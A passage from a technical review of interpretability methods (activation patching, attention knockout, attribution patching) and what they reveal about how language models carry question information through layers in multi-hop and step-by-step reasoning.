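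Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact expression for the gap between the two tests. Let $Y_{qm}$ be the logit difference when the question contains the number $q$ and the patched component has the value it would have for the number $m$. The interaction between the component and the rest of the model is

$$\text{INT} = Y_{55} - Y_{65} - Y_{56} + Y_{66} = 3 - 1.5 - 2 + (-3) = -3.5$$

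The reverse patch has an effect of 1, which is the clean patch's 4.5 plus the interaction of −3.5. A negative interaction means the component matters less when the rest of the model also has the right number, which often suggests a backup.

The interaction is zero if the later layers respond linearly to the changes. Its upper limit grows with how far the patch moves the component and how much the rest of the model differs between the runs, so it tends to be small when the prompts are similar. On a task where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the two patches ranked GPT-2's attention heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On a task with less similar prompts, the correlation in GPT-2 XL was 0.10.

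A successful clean patch therefore doesn't prove that a component is the model's only route from question to answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls that inference a common overstatement and recommends testing in both directions as a partial remedy.

### Attention knockout

Patching changes what a vector contains, while attention knockout stops a token from attending to it. Knockout uses the transformer's existing causal mask, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a term $m_{tj}$ added to the attention scores before the softmax. The term is normally 0 for earlier tokens and $-\infty$ for later ones. To block the last token from attending to "5", researchers set the term for that pair to $-\infty$ as well, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. If the logit difference falls when they do this in layers 12 to 18 but not elsewhere, the model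 relies on the last token attending to "5" in those layers.

In an influential use of the method, Geva and colleagues (2023) found that critical information in simple factual prompts flowed to the last token from the non-subject words in the early layers and from the subject in the middle and upper layers (summarised in Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024, *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*). A knockout study of reasoning can similarly test which layers need access to the question, and from which positions in the trace.

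Blocking a connection also raises the head's other weights. In the earlier example, the head's weights were 0.7 on the first token, 0.2 on "5" and 0.1 on "4". Knocking out "5" raises the other two to 0.875 and 0.125, so the head also copies more of the 4, which may partly explain a lower logit for "7". Knockout also removes everything the head would have read at that position, whereas a patch from 5 to 6 changes only what depends on the number.

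A knockout can also miss a dependence. If information about the 5 has already been copied to the question mark's position, the last token can get the number from there even when its attention to "5" is blocked. To prevent this, researchers must block the last token's attention to every question token from "5" onwards.

### Holding the trace fixed or writing it again

When a model reasons in steps, the question affects the answer both directly and through the reasoning trace the model writes. Suppose the trace ends with "12 − 5 =" and the model is about to write the answer. If researchers change the 5 in the question to a 6 but leave the trace unchanged, the model will probably still write 7. If they let it write the trace again, it will probably write "12 − 6 = 6".

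The logit difference between "7" and "6" might be as follows in the four possible combinations (again with invented figures):

| Number in the question | End of the trace | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 − 5 = | +3.0 |
| 6 | 12 − 5 = | +2.6 |
| 5 | 12 − 6 = | −2.8 |
| 6 | 12 − 6 = | −3.0 |

Changing both the question and the trace lowers the logit difference by 6. Changing only the question lowers it by 0.4, the direct effect. Changing the trace as well lowers it by a further 5.6, the effect that passes through the written steps. Changing the trace first instead gives 5.8 for the trace and 0.2 for the question. The two splits differ because of the same kind of interaction that makes clean and reverse patches give different results.

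The effect of a patch also depends on whether the trace is fixed or regenerated. Patching the question's vectors while the trace is fixed measures only their direct effect on the answer. If the model regenerates the trace, the patch stays in the key-value cache as it writes, so the test also measures the effect that passes through the steps. A patch that appears to do nothing with a fixed trace may therefore fully restore the answer when the trace is regenerated.

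Fixing the trace keeps its words the same, but each token's hidden vectors can still change when the question does. At the minus sign, for example, the model may compute that the next number should be 6 even though the fixed text continues with 5, and it can use that vector when it processes later tokens. The direct effect therefore includes any information that travels through hidden vectors at trace positions. To exclude it, researchers must freeze those vectors too.

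The recovered share is also unreliable in this setting. With a fixed trace, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is only 0.4, so a patch that moves the logit difference by 0.2 scores 0.5. Reporting the raw change makes more sense, as does testing the model at the minus sign, where the trace doesn't yet contain the 5 and the next-token logits of "5" and "6" show whether the model is reading the question.

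Regenerating the trace lets researchers test a broader question, but it takes far more computation because each patch requires a full generation, which may run to thousands of tokens, instead of a single pass. The new trace may also differ in wording and length, so its positions no longer match those of the old one. Sampling adds random variation, so researchers have to generate several traces for each patch and compare how often each answer appears.

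Causal tracing can be hard to interpret even when the model has a written reasoning trace to work from. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small 12-layer transformers on artificial tasks, either to answer directly or to write a trace first. When the models compared or sorted items directly, the vectors that mattered for the answer were concentrated in layers 1 to 7. With a trace in the context, causal tracing showed no clear link between any token and the answer on these tasks. On a task that chains two lookups, which only the models with a trace learned, a clear pattern appeared in the middle and upper layers.

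The answer can still depend on the text when the map is blank. If the question and the trace both contain the information, restoring or damaging one vector may change little. Pengmei and colleagues take the results to mean that writing out the steps leads to more distributed representations. They trained their models on symbols rather than ordinary language, and the models are much smaller than the ones people use for reasoning.

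### Attribution patching as an approximation

Exact patching needs a separate run for every site. A question of 60 tokens in a model with 32 layers has 1,920 residual vectors, and many more sites if researchers test each head. Heimersheim and Nanda mention attribution patching as a fast approximation for large models. It estimates the effect of every clean patch from the gradient in the corrupted run:

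$$\Delta \text{LD} \approx \left(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{LD}}{\partial h}\bigg|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The difference between the two vectors comes from two ordinary runs, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for all sites. The compute needed therefore hardly depends on the number of sites.

Suppose the clean and corrupted vectors differ by 2 units in the direction that affects the answer, and the slope in the corrupted run is 1.8. The estimated effect is 2 × 1.8 = 3.6, or 60% of the output gap between the runs. The exact patch recovers 75%, so the slope must get steeper between the corrupted and clean vectors. If the slope had been zero in the corrupted run, the estimate would have been zero too. This saturation problem also affects attention multiplied by its gradient.

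The estimate is exact if the later layers respond linearly, and tends to get worse as the two vectors move apart. It should therefore work better for small changes to a single head than for replacing a whole residual vector. Researchers can use it to shortlist sites and then patch them exactly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used exact patching throughout because they wanted to measure the effects that a linear estimate leaves out.

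### Vectors outside their normal range

A model is not trained on embeddings with large amounts of random noise added, so its response to them may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small. They used a much-studied task in which the model must complete a text such as "John and Mary went shopping. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Several attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end.

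In clean runs, the name mover heads gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads behaved the same way, but with the names' roles reversed. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads gave 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that guide the name movers recovered the full logit difference after the swap (a share of 1.04), but only 0.49 of it after the noise.

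The choice between noise and a token swap also affects the result that made causal tracing well known. In GPT-2 XL, noise gives a clear peak in the MLP blocks around layer 16, but a token swap gives a much weaker one. Across several settings, the peak under noise was 2 to 5 times higher. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, though, the swap gave the sharper peak. The amount of noise matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a model can still complete the fact with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

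A patch that replaces only part of a vector can also produce an abnormal one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a model's normal vectors lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. The paper reports abnormal vectors in three common kinds of intervention. Some are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others can activate a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text. This pathway may still produce the expected answer.

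Copying a whole vector from another real question avoids the problem at the patched site. But the later layers may still receive a 5 from one place and a 6 from another, a combination no ordinary question would produce.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily researchers could detect interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism. They planted pathways in four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. These pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could become active during an intervention. Liu and Chen then switched them off to see which successful interventions depended on them. Measuring how far the patched vector was from its nearest normal neighbours did not help identify those interventions. On a pronoun task, this measure did worse than chance in all four models.

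Methods that search for the best direction to patch were especially prone to finding the planted pathways. For the three kinds of pathway that drive individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of one such method's successes on the pronoun task came mainly through the planted pathway.

The problem seems rarer in unmodified models. Liu and Chen limited later neurons to their normal ranges and checked whether successful interventions still worked. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on abnormal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one task, but only when Liu and Chen used the search method and barred it from the directions the model normally uses. These figures may be too low, because the check is much less reliable when every neuron stays within its range and only the combination is abnormal.

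### Compensation by other components

Other parts of a model can compensate for a disabled component, which makes a necessary component look dispensable. In the task with John and Mary, backup heads take over when researchers disable the name movers. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups restore about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, if a head in the pens problem adds 2 to the logit difference, disabling it might lower the difference by only 0.6.

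Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the clean output of one name mover head in GPT-2 small into the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than patching any other head. Patching the same head's corrupted output into the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth.

Testing many heads together doesn't remove the problem. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads known to perform the task with corrupted ones, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they did this to all 144 heads in the model. The other 118 heads normally help with the task, but they push towards the wrong name when the 26 are corrupted. A weak effect from one reverse patch or knockout is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't use the question at that point.

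### The metric and the choice of examples

A recovered share of 0.5 can come from a patch that carries no information about the 5. In the corrupted run, the logit of "6" is 3 higher than that of "7". A patch that garbles the last vector may make the two logits equal, which moves the difference from −3 to 0, halfway to its clean value. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits separately for this reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends control patches from unrelated runs. In the pens problem, researchers could patch in the vector from a question in which Tom gives away 2. If the patch carries the number, the logit of "10" should rise instead of that of "7".

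Measuring probability also distorts the results, but differently: it exaggerates the difference between strong and weak sites. If "6" and "7" are the only plausible answers, a patch that recovers 75% of the logit difference recovers 85% of the difference in probability, and one that recovers 25% recovers only 15%. With token swaps in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the MLP effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference.

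Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. If the corruption has already reduced that answer's probability to 0.03, a harmful head can't lower it much further. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two known harmful heads in GPT-2 small when they used probability, but found both when they used the logit difference.

The choice of examples can also change the map. Meng and colleagues' collection includes 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, and later studies often reused them. Saynova and colleagues found that the model had probably completed 510 of these by using a shortcut, such as guessing a person's country from their name. Another test suggested that the model was unlikely to have memorised 365 of the facts, because so few people look up their subjects.

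They then built separate sets of examples for recall, shortcuts and guesses, and ran causal tracing on each. Recall depended on MLP blocks in the middle layers at the subject, as Meng and colleagues had found. Shortcuts and guesses depended on late MLP blocks at the last token. Averaging over all correct answers would have mixed these patterns. Studies of reasoning face the same risk if they keep every problem that a model answers correctly, because the model may have solved some without using all the conditions in the question.

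### Where a patch works and where the model reads

The strongest sites on a patching map need not be where the model reads the question. In the invented map above, patching the last token at layer 25 recovers 98% of the logit difference because the model read the number well before that layer, and the patched vector already contains the result. Patching "5" in layer 5 works because all the information about the number still has to pass through that one vector. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes the sites that activation patching finds as points where information becomes effective, including bottlenecks and components that route it onwards. The parameters that produce the information may be elsewhere.

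A patch can also supply information at a point where the model wouldn't normally have it. Adding the 5 to the vector at the minus sign might correct a model that wrote "12 − 4", even if the model gets the 5 at another layer or in another form in successful runs.

Researchers also need to intervene on successful runs to find out how the model retrieves the condition. They can block attention from the minus sign to "5" in a narrow band of layers, then check whether the model stops writing the 5 and whether restoring only the blocked heads' outputs brings it back. If the same layers matter for problems with different numbers and wording, they are probably where the model normally reads the condition.

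## Question information when the intermediate steps are not written out

If a model answers the pens question without writing a trace, only the layers above the one that computes the 12 can use that result. The answer can be wrong even when the stored vectors keep the question intact, because an intermediate result may be computed so high in the network that too few layers remain to use it.

Most experiments on this problem use facts instead of sums. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Researchers call each step a hop and Lennon the bridge entity. The question gives the song and the two relations, and the model has to recall the facts from its weights.

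### Where each hop happens

In the early study *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested whether a model recalls Stevie Wonder more strongly when the prompt mentions him only as the singer of "Superstition". According to the survey by Pan and colleagues, LLaMA-2 models recalled the bridge entity (here, Stevie Wonder) reliably but often failed to apply it to the second hop.

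In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where each hop happens in six open models of 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-hop questions and, for each model, dropped those it could answer from part of the wording. For example, a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may not need to identify the performer.

To read a vector, they used Patchscopes, a method that inserts it into a second prompt. That prompt describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and then ends with a placeholder. If the vector from "Imagine" takes the placeholder's position and the model goes on to describe John Lennon, the vector contained Lennon in some form. The table gives the average layer at which the method first found each entity:

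| Model (layers) | Bridge entity, right answers | Bridge entity, wrong answers | Final answer, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

When a model answers correctly, the lower layers add information to the vector at the last token of "Imagine" until it represents Lennon, at an average relative depth (layer number divided by number of layers) of 0.14 to 0.34. Attention in the middle layers then carries this information to the last token of the question, where Yoko Ono appears at a relative depth of 0.38 to 0.51. In higher layers, MLP blocks promote the answer more than attention does. In LLaMA 2 13B, the output of at least one MLP block ranked the predicted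 word first in 68.5% of correct cases, compared with 28.8% for attention.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model performed both hops. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" in the same training text can answer without working out the year. Pan and colleagues' survey reports that performance dropped by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed such shortcuts. The filter in *Hopping Too Late* catches only shortcuts that still work with part of the question missing, so others may remain.

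### A first hop that finishes too late

Biran and colleagues also collected questions that a model got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly when asked separately. Patchscopes found the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of these cases, nearly as often as in the cases the model got right (46% to 75%). Many of the failures therefore happened after the model had identified the bridge entity.

Biran and colleagues attribute the failures to timing. If the fact about Lennon's spouse is available only in certain layers, and Lennon appears only in later layers, the model can't look the fact up. The averages in the table support this only weakly. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in wrong answers, by 0.2 to 3 layers. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

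An intervention called back-patching gives better evidence. Researchers copy a vector from a higher layer into a lower layer at the same token and let the model continue from there. If Lennon first appears at layer 15, for instance, moving that vector down to layer 5 gives the model ten more layers to use it. In up to 66% of the wrong cases, some back-patch produced the correct answer. But a case counts as repaired if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Choosing the right pair requires knowing the answer, so 66% is an upper limit on what the method could correct in practice.

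Timing may not explain every failure either. Patchscopes also decoded the right answer from the last token's vector in 33% to 65% of the cases the model got wrong. These figures could overstate how often the model had already computed the answer, because the second prompt gives the vector more layers to complete the hop. Still, they suggest that the model sometimes reached the right answer, such as Yoko Ono, and then output something else.

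### Logit flow and the competing answer

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found a reason a model might do this. Their prompts put the relations after the entity, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is", so the causal mask prevents information about "spouse" from reaching the vectors at "mother".

Their method, logit flow, splits the output of every attention head and MLP block into small parts, which they call neurons. A neuron $v$ in a high layer gets a score for how much it raises the log-probability of the prediction $s$ when added to the vector $h$ that enters its layer:

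$$\text{Imp}(v) = \log p(s \mid h + v) - \log p(s \mid h)$$

Neurons in low layers seldom raise the prediction directly. Yu and colleagues score these by how strongly they activate the 300 most important attention neurons above them. The result is a map of layers and token positions that shows where the prediction builds up. On 889 one-hop questions such as "Mozart's mother is", the map for Llama2-7B showed four stages:

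1. In entity subject enrichment, MLP neurons in the lower layers add features of Mozart at the position of the name.
2. In entity attribute extraction, attention neurons at the same position draw out attributes, including both "Maria" and "Leopold".
3. In relation subject enrichment, MLP neurons at "mother" and at the last token build on these attributes.
4. In relation attribute extraction, attention and MLP neurons at those later positions pick out the attribute that fits "mother", which is "Maria".

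The causal mask prevents the vectors at "Mozart" from favouring Maria over Leopold. Yu and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the two names' logits layer by layer. The difference began to grow only at the later positions, after the second stage.

One test of two-hop questions, such as "Who is the spouse of Mozart's mother?", used 568 cases in which all three entities were people and compared the right answer with two likely wrong ones. Llama2-7B preferred the right answer (Leopold) in 52.3% of cases. In 42.4%, it preferred the bridge entity (Maria), which is the answer after only the first hop. In the other 5.3%, it preferred the answer that skips the first relation (Mozart's own spouse, Constanze).

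The failure arises in relation attribute extraction. Runs that ended in "Maria" drew more heavily on the position of "mother" than runs that ended in "Leopold", even though the model needs the mother to find her spouse. The upper layers at "mother" already strongly predict "Maria", because the next word could have been "is". When the last token reads that position at layer 28 of 32, it copies this prediction too. The parameters that link Maria and "spouse" to Leopold lie in layers 20 to 31, and only those from layer 28 up can still process the copied information. They raise Leopold's logit a little, but the copied vector raises Maria's more.

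In this account, as in that of Biran and colleagues, the bridge entity arrives late. The difference is that here the upper layers still contain some of the knowledge for the second hop, but the bridge entity's own logit outweighs it. So the information from "mother" reaches the last token, but the relation "spouse" has too little effect. Activation patching and logit flow in two Llama 3 models gave similar results, though all of this evidence comes from factual questions with one or two hops.

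### Back attention

If the bridge entity arrives too high, one remedy is to send it back down. Ordinary attention takes queries, keys and values from the same layer. Back attention, which Yu and colleagues propose, takes queries from a low layer $h_s$ and keys and values from higher layers $h_t$:

$$B = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h_s W_Q\,(h_t W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) h_t W_V W_O$$

The model first runs as usual. It then adds $B$ to the input of the low layer and runs again from there, so the lower layers at the last token can look up Maria's spouse.

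Yu and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to sum two-digit numbers. A one-layer model reached 83.8% accuracy, a one-layer model with back attention reached 93.8%, and an ordinary two-layer model reached 92.5%. The back-attention model has 56.7% as many parameters as the two-layer model, but it runs its single layer twice, so it doesn't reduce computation in the same proportion.

They also added back attention at layer 6 of five existing models and trained only the new part. These are the results on TwoHop, the factual questions from *Hopping Too Late*, and SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems:

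| Model | TwoHop, before | TwoHop, after | SVAMP, before | SVAMP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 11.5% | 47.8% | 55.7% | 69.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 8.8% | 42.7% | 56.0% | 70.7% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 6.5% | 37.0% | 44.3% | 62.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.8% | 40.1% | 63.0% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.9% | 34.6% | 81.7% | 83.0% |

Across all five datasets, the gains ranged from 1.3 to 67.8 percentage points. The comparison favors back attention, because the models that used it were trained on each task and the originals were not. Ordinary fine-tuning would probably account for part of the gain. In the Mozart example, the new attention at layer 6 of the last token focused on layers 27 to 30 at "mother", which suggests that the mechanism works as intended. Generating each token requires about 1.8 times as much computation as before.

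### How many steps fit into one pass

Facts stored in the weights are available only in certain layers. If all the facts are in the question, the main limit is how quickly attention can connect them. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts that list links such as A→B, B→C and C→D in any order, followed by a question about where a chain of a given length from A ends.

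A model that connected one link per layer would need a layer for every step. Pan and colleagues' survey describes a small transformer that works like this, climbing a tree by one level per layer. But different tokens can connect links at the same time, and three layers are then enough for three steps:

1. In the first layer, the second token of each link reads the first, so separate tokens hold A–B, B–C and C–D.
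2. In the second layer, tokens with a letter in common combine. The last token of the prompt, which holds A, reads A–B. Whichever of B–C and C–D comes later in the prompt reads the other and now holds B–C–D.
3. In the third layer, the last token finds the B it shares with B–C–D and reaches D.

Under these rules, the greatest number of steps $S$ for a model with $L$ attention layers satisfies

$$2^{L-1} - 1 \;\le\; S \;\le\; \frac{3^{L-1} - 1}{2}$$

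For three layers, the bound is either 3 or 4 links, depending on their order in the prompt. To follow a fourth link, D→E, the last token must be able to attend to a single position that holds all the links from B to E by the end of the second layer. Only the C→D token shares letters with both neighbouring links, B→C and D→E, and the causal mask lets it attend to them only if both come earlier in the prompt.

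The 3-layer transformer that Tian and colleagues trained solved all three-step problems, 46.1% of four-step problems and 25.1% of five-step problems. On four-step problems, its accuracy was about 90% when the link C→D came after both neighbouring links in the prompt and about 20% otherwise. In a random ordering, C→D comes after both a third of the time, so the expected accuracy is 43%, close to the measured 46.1%. Both kinds of prompt contain the same facts, and the model stores all of them, but in the unfavourable order no token collects them in time.

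The lower bound for a 32-layer model is over two billion steps, so these rules can't explain why models of that size fail at two hops. The rules assume that vectors are wide enough to hold everything and that every layer can make the needed connections. Real models have to learn to make these connections, and on some tasks they barely do.

He and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply sequences of elements from a group of 60, where the order of multiplication matters. Without written steps, models with 2, 4 and 8 layers kept track of about 8, 30 and 110 elements. Models that wrote down every running product solved sequences of up to 128 elements, the longest tested.

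He and colleagues then gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the same problem in words, described as a series of rotations of an object. With its full reasoning trace, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time on four rotations. Without the trace, no model exceeded 3% on any sequence of 4 to 16 rotations, where guessing gives 1.7%. A two-layer network trained for the task can handle eight steps, so too few layers can't be why Qwen3-32B failed at four without the trace.

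Training therefore strongly affects how much of its depth a model can use. Pan and colleagues' survey cites a finding that the data needed to learn unwritten reasoning grows exponentially with the number of steps. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

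### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some models get extra passes without writing words. After reading the question, such a model feeds the final-layer vector at its last position back in as the next input, in place of a token. It does this a fixed number of times and then answers in text. Two much-studied versions are Coconut and CODI. Coconut's training replaces written steps with vectors a few at a time. During CODI's training, the model's internal vectors just before the answer are matched to those it has after writing out its reasoning.

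*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) examines a 3-layer CODI model on a task with known intermediate results. Starting with the first number in a list, the model must repeatedly multiply by the next number, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. For 6, 9 and 4, the correct results are 5 (the remainder of 55) and then 21.

With three input numbers, the model used two separate routes. When Liang and Pan corrupted the last number, patching clean vectors into the six hidden steps never restored the right answer, but patching a clean vector into the answer position after the second layer always did. The model evidently reads the last number directly from the question when it answers. When they corrupted the second number, patching the marker that opens the hidden steps could restore every answer. Patching the first hidden step restored about 80%, patching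 the second restored about 70%, and patching later steps restored none.

Yet the intermediate result could be decoded from all six hidden steps, including the third step onward, where changing it had no effect. The answer position probably still read the corrupted value from earlier steps.

On longer lists, with four to 31 rounds of multiplication, Liang and Pan could reliably decode only the last one or two intermediate results. Patching the hidden steps generally helped less when the corrupted number came earlier in the list. Allowing up to 20 hidden steps did not produce a longer chain of intermediate results.

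Some of this fading removes only information that the answer doesn't need. Multiplying by 10, for instance, leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50, so most of what came before no longer matters. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and erase some information. When Liang and Pan changed the divisor to a prime such as 41, every number in the list continued to matter. Accuracy on long lists then fell sharply, and even the last intermediate result could no longer be decoded.

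Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested the latent reasoning methods Coconut and CODI in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models gave almost the same answers without their six hidden steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could answer directly, with hidden steps, or with written steps. On school-level arithmetic, hidden steps beat direct answers by at most 5.9 percentage points, and written steps beat hidden steps by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

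In their original arithmetic models, they could decode a complete correct solution from the hidden steps in 65% to 93% of right answers if they also allowed numbers taken from the question. Without those numbers, the rate fell to between 8% and 17% in three of the four models. The hidden steps in these models seem to hold results such as the 12, while numbers such as the 5 stay in the question. This fits Liang and Pan's finding that the last number takes a direct route, though decoding alone doesn't show that the models use what the hidden steps contain.

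Hidden steps don't remove the limit on depth either. A proof by He and colleagues shows that a fixed number of hidden steps has the same kind of limit as a single pass, because the number of passes doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

### How far up the network the question is still needed

If the last token has read everything it needs by some layer, changes to the question's vectors above that layer shouldn't matter. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested this in four models of 6 to 7 billion parameters. From a chosen layer upwards, they froze the vectors of all earlier tokens, replaced them with noise or skipped attention altogether. The table shows how much of the network tolerated each change on two simple tasks:

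| Change | Naming a capital city | Adding and subtracting single digits |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing earlier tokens' vectors | About the upper half | About the upper half |
| Replacing them with noise | About the top 30% | About the top 10% |
| Skipping attention | Similar to noise | None |

Freezing stops further processing of the question but leaves it readable. It does little harm, which suggests that the question's vectors are largely ready halfway through the layers. The noise test shows how far into the layers the model still reads them. For capitals, the last token has the information it needs after roughly 70% of the layers, while in arithmetic it continues to draw on earlier tokens almost until the last layer. Skipping attention is a harsher test because it also stops a token from attending to itself.

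Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also swapped the vectors of one country for those of another. When they replaced "Italy" with "France" in the lower two thirds of the network, the models answered "Paris". When they did so in the top third, the models still answered "Rome".

The cut-off varies a lot between models and tasks. On questions about a paragraph of text, the vectors could be frozen with little harm from about layer 20 of 32 in Llama2-7B, but only from layer 30 in Mistral-7B. On news summaries, noise lowered both models' scores substantially, even when it was added near the top layer. Yu and colleagues' results are consistent with this variation, since Llama2-7B was still reading the position of "mother" at layer 28 when it failed at the second hop.

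Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that models could save memory by skipping attention in the upper layers and no longer caching those layers' keys and values. That might work for recalling a capital city, but performance on their arithmetic test fell to chance regardless of the layer at which skipping began.

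## The layers and heads that carry the question into written reasoning

A model that writes out its steps can work from the question to the answer over several passes. It reads the question as it writes a step, reads earlier steps as it writes later ones, and reads the whole trace of steps as it answers. Researchers have studied all three stages in open models with up to 34 billion parameters, mostly on problems with short, regular traces. Some changed the model's internal vectors or text to see what failed, while others only recorded which tokens its attention heads attended to.

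### An early map of Llama 2

*How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) provided one of the first maps of these links, using logic problems in the style of PrOntoQA, a collection about invented creatures. In a problem of this kind, wumpuses are loud, zorps are wumpuses and Sam is a zorp, and the model has to work out whether Sam is loud. After six worked examples, it writes "Sam is a zorp. Zorps are wumpuses. Sam is a wumpus. Wumpuses are loud. Sam is loud." Because it can't recall these facts from its weights, it has to get them from the question. It must get "loud" from the question to write the fourth sentence, just as it must get the 5 in the pens problem, but it can get "loud" from its own fourth sentence when it writes the fifth.

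Dutta and colleagues studied Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads. They looked for heads whose output, sent straight to the unembedding layer, already gave the right next word. All of these heads were in layer 16 or above, at least halfway through the model. The researchers then worked backwards from these heads to the positions they drew on. When the model restated a fact, the heads mostly took the word from the question. When it drew a conclusion, as in the third and fifth sentences, more heads took the word from the trace. Several heads often supplied the same word at once from different places. A few took it from the worked examples, where it had played a different role.

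In the lower half of the network, heads instead moved information between words that the problem links, such as from "zorps" to "wumpuses". A non-linear probe, but not a linear one, could use the vectors of two words to classify whether the problem linked them, denied the link or didn't mention one. It worked best at layers 10 to 15 (a relative depth of 0.31 to 0.47). Above layer 16, the heads' outputs increasingly matched word pairs from the prompt.

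Most of this evidence is attribution, based on attention patterns and decoded outputs. Dutta and colleagues did intervene to narrow down the heads, replacing the outputs of 475 to 663 of them with average values. The model kept 88% to 100% of its accuracy, depending on the step. This shows that the model doesn't need about half its heads for these problems, but it doesn't show that the remaining heads use what they attend to.

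### Reading facts and rules

Patching gives stronger evidence about the first link. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on problems that list facts and rules. At each step of the trace, the model selects one or more known facts, then a rule that applies to them, and writes the conclusion. The models were least confident when choosing which fact to select, whether to select another, and which rule to apply.

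For each of these choices, Nguyen and colleagues built pairs of prompts of equal length in which a changed fact or rule led to a different choice. They patched single heads at two places. A patch at the changed words tests whether a head helps to take in the fact or rule, and a patch at the token just before the choice tests whether it helps to make the choice. In all five models, the first kind of head was in earlier layers than the second. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the leading heads were in these layers:

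| Role | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a rule | 10 and 12 | 0.31 and 0.38 |
| Matching a rule's conditions to known facts | 13 and 14 | 0.41 and 0.44 |
| Selecting a rule | 17 and 28 | 0.53 and 0.88 |
| Selecting a fact | 18 and 30 | 0.56 and 0.94 |

Very few heads determine the model's choices. Nguyen and colleagues found that patching the top 3% of heads at the token before the choice recovered nearly all of the logit difference for selecting a fact or rule, and roughly 60% to 85% for deciding whether to select another fact. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching a single head recovered over 30% of the logit difference for selecting a rule.

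Patching the same number of heads at the changed facts and rules recovered much less. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that many heads carry the same information, so no small group is enough and the others compensate for any loss. Another, simpler reason may be that patching some heads at a changed word leaves the word's own starting vector in the residual stream, where it is still available to later tokens. These "reading heads" also work at the question's own positions, so they help store the facts in a usable form. The heads that fetch the facts for the trace must work at trace positions, and some of them are probably among the 3%.

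The information also moves within the question before the trace begins. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) patched residual vectors in problems that give the truth values of some variables, then a logical expression, then a query. In Qwen3-8B, the patches that mattered were at the truth values in early layers, at the expression's last token in middle layers, and at the query's last token in late layers. The other three models showed the same pattern, although the information reached the query earliest in the Llama model.

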